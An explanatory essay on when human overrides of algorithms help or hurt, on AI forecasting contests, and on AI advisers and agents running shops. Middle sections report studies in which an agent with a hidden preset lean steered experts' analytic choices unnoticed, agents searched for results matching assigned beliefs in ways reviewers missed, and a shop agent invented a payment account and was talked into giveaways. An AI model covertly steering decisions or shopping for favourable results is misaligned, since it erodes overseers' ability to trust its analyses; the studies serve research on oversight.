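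The economists then measured how often recruiters hired against the test. They counted one exception for every pair in which a yellow applicant got a job and a green one in the same pool did not, or a red applicant got a job and a yellow or green one did not. They divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose 10 green and 10 yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the recruiter hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of six greens, which makes six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, the most possible, so the exception rate is 12%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

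A high exception rate can result from either good judgment or bias. In the paper's model, a recruiter values each applicant at (1 − k)a + kb, where a is the applicant's worth to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the recruiter, such as a shared hobby, and k is the weight the recruiter gives to b. The recruiter also has a private impression of a, perhaps from the interview. A more accurate impression and a larger k both lead to more exceptions. But more accurate impressions lead to better hires and a larger k leads to worse ones, so the quality of the hires can show whether bias is present.

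Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time than those hired by colleagues at the same location with similar applicants. The test also helped less where exceptions were common, lengthening stays by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

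The data recorded hires but not job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look as if he had ignored the test. The result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that exceptions improved it.

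The power to make exceptions was not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than a field experiment. It also compares recruiters who made many exceptions with those who made few, so a few well-chosen exceptions might still be better than none.

### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

A retailer of replacement car parts ran the experiment that the hiring study lacked. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports the results, and George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the setting. A car has about 30,000 parts, few of which fit other models, and the retailer's stock sold only about once a year. Customers whose cars have broken down will not wait for a part, so each store has to guess which parts its customers will need.

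The company built a tool that flagged weak products for removal from a store's shelves. It forecast demand for each part in each store using local car registrations, the weather and the product's history. The buyers who chose the stores' stock rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the parts.

In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly selected stores and ignored them in others. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market.

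A new part has no sales history from which software can forecast demand. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and buy parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are selling. The researchers learned from interviews that buyers often heard this kind of news from suppliers. The interviews don't show how much of the gain came from it.

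Suppose new products bring in 5% of profit (an invented figure) when stores ignore every override. A 23% gain on those products would raise total profit by 1.15%. The retailer could therefore earn more by honoring overrides only for new products than by honoring all of them or none. The experiment did not test this rule, and buyers might respond by finding reasons to call old products new. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested instead that buyers choose which products the company carries and that the algorithm distribute them among the stores.

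### Why overrides help in some decisions and hurt in others

A manager who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve on its results if he can recognize when it is wrong. Suppose software gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations right, and every mistake costs the same. If a manager overrides 10 and is right in six cases, the company gets 72 right. If he overrides 50 without any special insight, he corrects about 15 mistakes and spoils about 35 good recommendations, leaving 50 right. The buyers' habit of rejecting more than half of the tool's choices was therefore risky unless the tool was poor or their information was very good.

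Private knowledge is one reason results differed for new and old car parts. The recruiters probably had less of it, since they met applicants briefly and generally did not supervise them afterward. Hoffman and colleagues think managers' impressions may be worth more for skilled or complex jobs. They cite research in which reviewers' judgments of scientific proposals contained useful information missing from the applicants' CVs and other measures.

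Managers can also overestimate how much they know. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research showing that interviewers are often too confident in their ability to read candidates. The recruiters never worked with the people they hired, so they heard little about their mistakes, which made those mistakes hard to correct.

Some overrides serve the manager's own aims. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010), a study of a supermarket chain, starts from the possibility that store managers depart from order advice because their incentives differ from the system's goal of minimizing costs. For example, if head office complains about empty shelves but never about spoiled food, a manager has reason to order too much, even though this costs the chain money. Managers may also override the system because they think it is bad. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*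 (2022) found that store managers departed from recommendations on both timing and quantity. They kept postponing recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended nothing.

Sometimes it is the software that has the wrong goal, as it would if it told Tesco to drop its loss-making but useful milk loaf. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes much worse mistakes by programs that set prices by tracking competitors. In one case, a textbook was priced at $23 million. In another, thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

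Two simple pricing rules can produce a price like the textbook's. If one seller's program always charges 30% more than a rival's, and the rival's always charges 1% less than the first, each round of adjustments raises the price by about 29%. A $50 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds. Both programs follow their rules correctly, but neither rule accounts for what a reader would pay. Anyone allowed to override the price would notice the problem immediately.

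A study may leave out the same goal as the software it evaluates. The car parts trial measured profit over 12 months. If some buyers kept slow-selling parts so that customers would come to rely on the store, any benefit after the first year would not show up in the results, and their overrides would look like mistakes.

### The results of the option not chosen

Companies usually cannot tell good overrides from bad ones from their own records, because they see results only for the option somebody chose. A firm that hires a yellow applicant over a green one learns how long the yellow applicant stayed, but not how long the green one would have stayed. Statisticians call this a selection problem.

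A recruiter's choices can make a useful test look useless. Suppose half the applicants the test rates green would stay in the job 160 days and half 80, while half the yellows would stay 140 days and half 60. Greens average 120 days and yellows 100, so the test is informative. Suppose also that the recruiter picks greens at random but can recognize the better yellows and hires only those. The firm's records will show yellows staying 140 days and greens 120, and an executive might conclude that the test ranks people backward. The records are accurate, but they leave out the yellows the recruiter turned away.

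The software's data has the same gap. The hiring test's maker learned which answers predicted success from people recruiters had already chosen to hire. A store that drops a part records no sales of it, so the forecasting tool may never receive data showing that customers kept asking for it. If nobody ever overrides a recommendation, the software gets no evidence about the options it didn't recommend.

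Hoffman and colleagues partly got around the problem by finding green applicants whom recruiters had passed over and then hired in a later month. These applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, although this estimate is imprecise. The results were clearer for applicants first passed over in favor of reds, with greens staying about 14% longer than those reds and yellows about 12% longer. But the comparison includes only applicants who were eventually hired, and they may differ from those who never were.

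Overrides are harder to evaluate in courts, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have returned to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to address this problem in bail decisions. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. As with the recruiters, a minority hidden by the average may have known something useful, so an employer or court that banned every override would lose their contribution.

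The car parts trial solved the problem most directly, because the retailer tried both options and assigned them to stores at random. Many companies could do something similar by ignoring a small random share of overrides and recording what happens. This would be harder to justify where a mistake could injure someone. It could also demoralize managers, a risk that Hoffman and colleagues raise about limiting discretion in general.

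### AI forecasters in 2026

The hiring test and the car parts tool each predicted one kind of outcome. AI models now make forecasts on almost any subject. Forecasting contests offer a relatively clean measure of their judgment because nobody knows the answers when the contestants make their predictions. The contestants are often general-purpose models inside a program that guides them through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

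Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average gap per question, where a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
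| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 result was a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so one team could still be modestly better. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

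In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Luck plays a part in any single season, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found, on a separate benchmark, that AI probably matches "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

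Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialized AI forecasters 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose models without special preparation a little over 61. A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100, and one who called every question 50-50 would score 50. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

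### Forecasting questions and organizational decisions

Contest questions are usually about what will happen, but a manager needs to know what would happen if the company did one thing instead of another. An accurate forecast can therefore mislead a manager who is choosing between actions.

Suppose half of a company's quarters bring weak demand and half strong, and the company cuts prices in 80% of the weak quarters and 20% of the strong ones. Suppose also that a price cut lowers the chance of falling sales from 90% to 70% in a weak quarter and from 30% to 10% in a strong one. Someone who knows only whether the company cut prices should forecast a 58% chance of falling sales if it did and 42% if it did not. Both forecasts are correct, but a manager who read them as advice would stop cutting prices, which would make falling sales more likely.

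Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests that an AI system could deal with this by forecasting results under many combinations of circumstances, changing only the decision within each. In the example, that means comparing weak quarters with weak quarters. This works only if the forecaster knows which circumstances matter. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on "if this, then what" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 believed that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. The institute is now testing AI on a strategy computer game, in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and continue playing. Real companies cannot replay their decisions this way, so they still face the selection problem.

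Contest questions also tend to be about public events, and AI can read much of the evidence about those. The car parts buyers' advantage came from private conversations. An AI forecaster might match them if it had the same news, but someone would first have to write it down and give it to the system.

Fast-changing fields are hard for both people and AI to predict. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In one example, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year.

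Making a forecast can be useful in itself. Harford argues that planning exercises help partly because they bring experts and decision-makers together to think through what might happen, and that people who only get a number from a machine miss that benefit.

A good decision also depends on what each outcome is worth. The product launch described earlier gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 80 if it fails, so the company should launch whenever the chance of success exceeds four ninths, or about 44%. An AI system with excellent forecasts could still recommend the wrong launches if it had the wrong figure for the cost of failure.

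## People who decide with an AI assistant or supervise an AI agent

AI competes against people in forecasting contests, but at work the two usually decide together. In some jobs, a person asks AI for advice and then makes the decision. In others, an AI agent does the work while a person watches and can step in.

### AI advice and confidence

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives, published in Harvard Business Review in 2025. Participants saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked with their peers. The ChatGPT users were more optimistic and overconfident than the peer group, and their forecasts were less accurate.

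The result on accuracy is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone forecast the price of the same stock. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ChatGPT users forecast $150 on average and the others $140. With the same method, the ChatGPT users would be less accurate than the others if the price turned out to be $135, but more accurate if it were $155. A fair test of accuracy would need forecasts for many stocks over many months. Peers may also have talked one another out of extreme forecasts, in which case part of the gap reflects the benefit of talking with colleagues rather than harm from ChatGPT.

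Research on language models suggests why ChatGPT might have encouraged optimism. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast short-term stock returns. The models forecast that trends would continue, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. A model with these biases would have forecast further gains from a steeply rising chart, but the experiment with executives did not test this explanation.

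AI advice can also make people less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School ran with 440 people. After a short conversation with another person, each participant decided how much money to give that person and predicted how much that person had given them. Participants then saw an estimate labeled as AI advice, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own, and made a final prediction. Participants were less confident after the advice, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it.

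The two experiments may have had different results because the executives could get advice that agreed with them, while the 440 participants always got advice that did not. Suppose someone is 70% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question and consults an independent adviser who is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should be about 78% sure if the adviser agrees and 61% sure if the adviser disagrees. So it is reasonable for her to lose some confidence after a disagreement, but she should gain confidence after agreement only if the adviser has independent evidence. ChatGPT may have been responding to the same rising price as the executives. Neither experiment compared the effects of agreement and disagreement, so this explanation is a guess.

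The second experiment also lacked a group that received no advice, so some of the drop in confidence might have come from answering the same question twice. But people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy used the advice more selectively. Among them, 48% of those who were unsure moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of those who were sure. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide. Managers also need to know when their confidence is justified if they are to override software only with good reason.

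### Analysts whose agent had a hidden lean

In both experiments, people made their own forecast before they saw any advice, whereas people working through a problem with an AI agent may hear its suggestion before they have formed a view. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

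In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data to evaluate an advice program for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then recommended either expanding the program or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the five decisions they faced.

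| Decision | One defensible option | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the program |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Expand the program | End it |

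A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each participant and each decision. The agent had instructions, hidden from participants, to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant guessed that the agent's positions were preset.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account from the German news site KIberblick, reports that participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When participants had already taken the opposite side before the agent argued against them, they switched in 60% of cases.

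The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's leans on the first four decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. The 82% is a rough figure because there were only 50 recommendations, and Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It suggests that an agent can steer a conclusion by influencing the earlier decisions that lead to it.

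Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendation as the other participants.

Analysts who leave the agent out of their explanations are not necessarily being dishonest. They normally explain a method by giving reasons for it, and a good reason is still good if someone else thought of it. But readers of these explanations would not learn that the analyst had heard a case for only one option. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. For 77% of the decisions, it stated its position before the participant had taken one, and for 39% the participant neither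 took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### Why a review for errors would miss the agent's influence

Suppose the program's advice raises a farm's harvest from 5 to 5.5 tonnes per hectare and its operating costs from $1,000 to $1,200 per hectare. Yield per hectare rises by 10%, but yield per $1,000 of costs falls by 8%, from 5 tonnes to about 4.6. An analyst who uses the first measure will probably recommend expanding the program, and one who uses the second will probably recommend ending it. Neither is mistaken, because yield per hectare suits a cooperative that is short of land, while yield per $1,000 suits one that is short of money. More data on harvests would not settle which measure matters more.

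The experiment therefore measured the agent's influence, not decision quality. Following the agent did not make an analysis wrong, but it meant that a coin flip often determined what the analysis measured, rather than the cooperative's priorities. Although the analysts had the formal authority to choose, the agent had much of the real authority.

KIberblick points out that a manager who checks such an analysis for errors will find none. To test how well review works, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, 2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens public support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the agents chose which models to try next. Each agent then tended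 to report a result that suited its assigned belief.

The agents reached different conclusions even when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes, but the gap was smaller. With the real data, the gap was 72% as large as the gap an earlier study found between human research teams with opposing views on immigration.

A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and reports from the two sides of each question passed at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each. In 31 of the 40, a majority of the reviewers found no major error. They worked from summaries about as detailed as a published paper and often disagreed with one another, so one reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a report is sound. Review caught some bad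 analyses, but it could not show that an agent had searched for a result that fit its belief.

Miao and colleagues propose showing where a reported result falls among the results that other reasonable analyses would have produced. If 3 of 100 plausible analyses support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, its "m-value" is 0.03, so readers can see that the result is unusual. In their study, each analysis took an agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 100 would cost about $168.

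Such a sample might still be too narrow if every analysis came from the same model. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran their agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many companies used the same agent, they could all make the same debatable choice, and each would see it as its own analysts' judgment.

The experiment had a single task with artificial data, and participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The agent was also told to take a side, which may have made it more persuasive than usual. A long-serving employee who had to defend the recommendation to the cooperative's members might have resisted the agent more.

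*AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarizes a theory that managers under time pressure will let AI replace their thinking, while those who must justify their decisions will use it to test their reasoning. Its creators have not tested it on managers.

Analysts could write down their own preference before consulting the agent, or ask it for the best argument for each option. Turner suggests standing instructions that tell the agent to point out each choice and explain why the analyst might choose differently. These steps are meant to counter the one-sided advice in the experiment, but the experiment did not test them. They would also take time, and saving time is a main reason to use an agent.

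### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists already spend part of the time AI saves them checking its output. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI's output and 46% spent more than a quarter.

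AI also sped up some stages of research more than others. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running physical experiments or collecting data. Biologists have to test a predicted protein in a laboratory, whereas mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules.

A longer list of ideas can still be valuable if people can tell which ones are promising. Suppose a laboratory can test eight ideas a month, and AI doubles the number it can choose from, from 10 to 20. If its scientists can recognize promising ideas, the best eight of 20 will usually be better than the best eight of 10. Otherwise, the eight they test will be no better on average, and they will have spent extra time reading the longer list. Simon made a similar argument about reporting systems: a tool that produces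 more information than it absorbs can add to the demands on people's attention.

The survey did not measure how good the untested ideas were, but Codreanu said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that many seemed worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly overestimated the time AI saved them.

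A trial found a similar mismatch between starting research and finishing it. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the company randomly gave two months of access to Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not adopted a coding agent before. Over six months, they started 14% more projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for new projects to become papers.

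The control group could also use AI. For example, 28% used it to check whether their results held up under different assumptions, compared with 39% of those given Claude Code. The trial therefore measured the effect of using somewhat more AI, not the effect of using AI at all. Scientists who had adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who had not, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

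### Customer service workers supervising an agent at Alibaba

Scientists can test an AI's ideas when they have time, but the supervisor of an AI customer service agent has to catch its mistakes while the customer is waiting. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. It covered 647 remote customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Of the workers, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise an AI agent from August 15 to 31, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves.

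The agent used a language model to identify the customer's problem, ask questions and follow Alibaba's standard procedures. It handled only routine problems, which made up 5.8% of chats, and the supervising workers still handled the rest. In one chat, a customer who had paid 653 complained of getting back only 598. The agent replied that there was no problem with the refund. A worker then took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and returned the remaining money.

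Alibaba built the system in May 2024, about two and a half years before December 2026. AI forecasters caught up with professionals over roughly the same period. A current agent would probably fail less often than Alibaba's did, so the workers' behavior as supervisors may be more relevant today than the agent's failure rate.

Routine chats were about 15% shorter in the group with the agent. Customers were about as likely to contact Alibaba again about the same problem within a week, but they rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared hours instead of days, repeat contacts were a statistically significant 2.5 percentage points higher, so the agent may have resolved slightly fewer problems.

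The supervising workers' other chats got about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers switched away from these chats less often and spent about six fewer seconds per chat on other things.

The agent handled so few chats that the small gain on the others offset its lower ratings. Across all chats, the average rating was 0.055 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant, and chats were about 3% shorter. If the effects on each kind of chat stayed the same, the agent would lower the average rating once it handled more than about 18% of chats. The true threshold could be higher, because handing over more chats might free more of the workers' attention.

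### When it helped to take over a chat

Software monitored the agent's chats and passed a chat to the supervisor when it detected signs of frustration or a request the agent could not handle. Workers could also step in on their own. Wang and colleagues compared each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start, matching them on factors such as the type of problem, the mood of the customer's first message and the worker's past record.

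| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Rating, in points | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software flagged a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) |

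People could repair technical failures, but it took extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers, whom the software usually passed on late in the chat. Workers then sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other two kinds of takeover, and were less likely to take the initiative. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as lost causes. When workers stepped in unprompted, they usually did so earlier, and the drop in ratings was smaller.

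These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because the chats people took over were not chosen at random. The software flagged some chats because the customer had become frustrated, while many of the matched chats had presumably gone smoothly, so ratings would have been lower in the flagged chats even if the worker's help had made a difference. Workers who stepped in on their own may have picked chats they thought they could save.

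Pay may also have affected how hard workers tried. Alibaba paid them by the number of chats. It adjusted that pay for quality on chats the agent could not handle, but not on routine chats, whether the agent or a person did the work. Workers therefore had a financial reason to save their best effort for the chats the agent could not handle, which may also help explain why those chats improved.

About two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that nobody took over. Customers in those chats were no more likely to contact Alibaba again, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as often as a person would have. Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked how the agent communicated. Supervisors watching for failures would have had no reason to step in, just as a reviewer looking for errors would have had no reason to question the analysts' choices. Only 17% of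 all chats were rated, so the ratings may not represent the average customer.

Alibaba could instead make supervision a separate job. Wang and colleagues think specialists might notice frustration sooner, but could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and wear themselves out dealing with angry people all day. The experiment did not test that arrangement. It also could not show whether workers became better supervisors with practice, because Alibaba began giving the agent to all workers on September 1, the day after the experiment ended, leaving no comparison group.

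## AI agents that run businesses, alone and in teams

Alibaba's agent handled only routine chats, and a worker could take over at any time. In other experiments, agents have set prices, ordered stock and hired staff with much less supervision. The leading AI labs seem more cautious with their own biggest decisions. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR assessed the agents inside four of these labs in 2026 and found no evidence that any lab relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The labs say, however, that agents write much of their code.

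In Kanke's own experiment, AI models produced worthwhile ideas but showed little skill at choosing among them, which suggests a reason for caution. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, every model proposed and ranked five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team. Separate agents then ran all the experiments, even those ranked last, so the results of rejected options, which are usually unknown, were visible. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than a random pick would have, but there was no evidence that they were better than the experiment the model had written down first.

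### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

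The AI agent Claudius lost money running a shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where employees could take the same drink for free. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

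Better information might have prevented some of these losses, but not the discounts. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. If the shop bought a drink for $2 and priced it at $2.50, the discount would cut the price to about $1.88, a loss of about 12 cents on nearly every sale. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. The AI models that ran simulated electronics importers also often identified a problem correctly and then responded badly.

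The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. The agent might have lost less money in an ordinary office, although any business that lets the public haggle with its agent will attract some customers who try this. The agent was also unpredictable. One night it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how it ended.

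### What improved the shop

Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) shows that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by the end of the year. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Its stock list showed what it had paid for each item, and it had software for tracking customers, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase.

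Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up the cost and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up, but they became realistic. Anthropic compared this procedure to bureaucracy, which preserves what an organization has learned from its mistakes.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but these two measures alone gave too favorable a picture of its performance. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. The shop recovered, but Anthropic suspects that it did so despite the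 chief executive's decisions.

The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of bad deals will together miss only 4%, but a second reviewer who always misses the same deals as the first adds nothing. Neither agent objected when an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, a contract that a 1958 American law forbids. Another employee had to tell them it was illegal. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, worked out better, and Anthropic credits the clear division between its job and Claudius's.

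Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and procedures at overlapping times and kept no shop unchanged for comparison. The business also expanded to New York and London during this period. The customers changed too, as employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Sales were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines in various companies' offices, with total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. At that scale, one bad order of metal cubes could outweigh the effect of a better tool. Anthropic could have learned more by adding one change at a time to randomly chosen machines.

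The improved shop was still easy to exploit. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the system. The reporters got it to give away a PlayStation and order a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

### Simulated profits and real shops

A simulation can hold everything constant except the model. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

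In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182, and the tenth-place model had $7,343. The best score had been rising by roughly $800 a month. The leading models worked steadily all year and found products at good prices.

Real shops have been much harder to run. Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Rent alone was $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, compared with $2 a day in the simulation. Sales in the simulation depend on factors such as price, season and weather, so a sensibly stocked machine will have customers, whereas a new store has to persuade people to come in.

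Luna found contractors, posted job advertisements and interviewed applicants, but it also bought too many candles. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, apparently having lost track of why it had bought them. Its scheduling mistakes closed the store for three days.

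Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. These errors were more basic than those in the newsvendor problem, which concerns how much of a product to order, because Mona ordered products that didn't suit the café.

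Stories like these circulate partly because they are entertaining, and nobody has counted how often new human managers make comparable mistakes. Luna's store lost around $13,000 early on, less than two months' rent, and a human manager might have lost as much. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favorable account of the café's first two weeks, though curiosity about an AI-run café may have brought in some of the customers. The San Francisco store's outlook had not improved by September, when Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that it had no customers and was losing money fast.

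### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs began a more systematic test with newer models, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five online businesses that they devised themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

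| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

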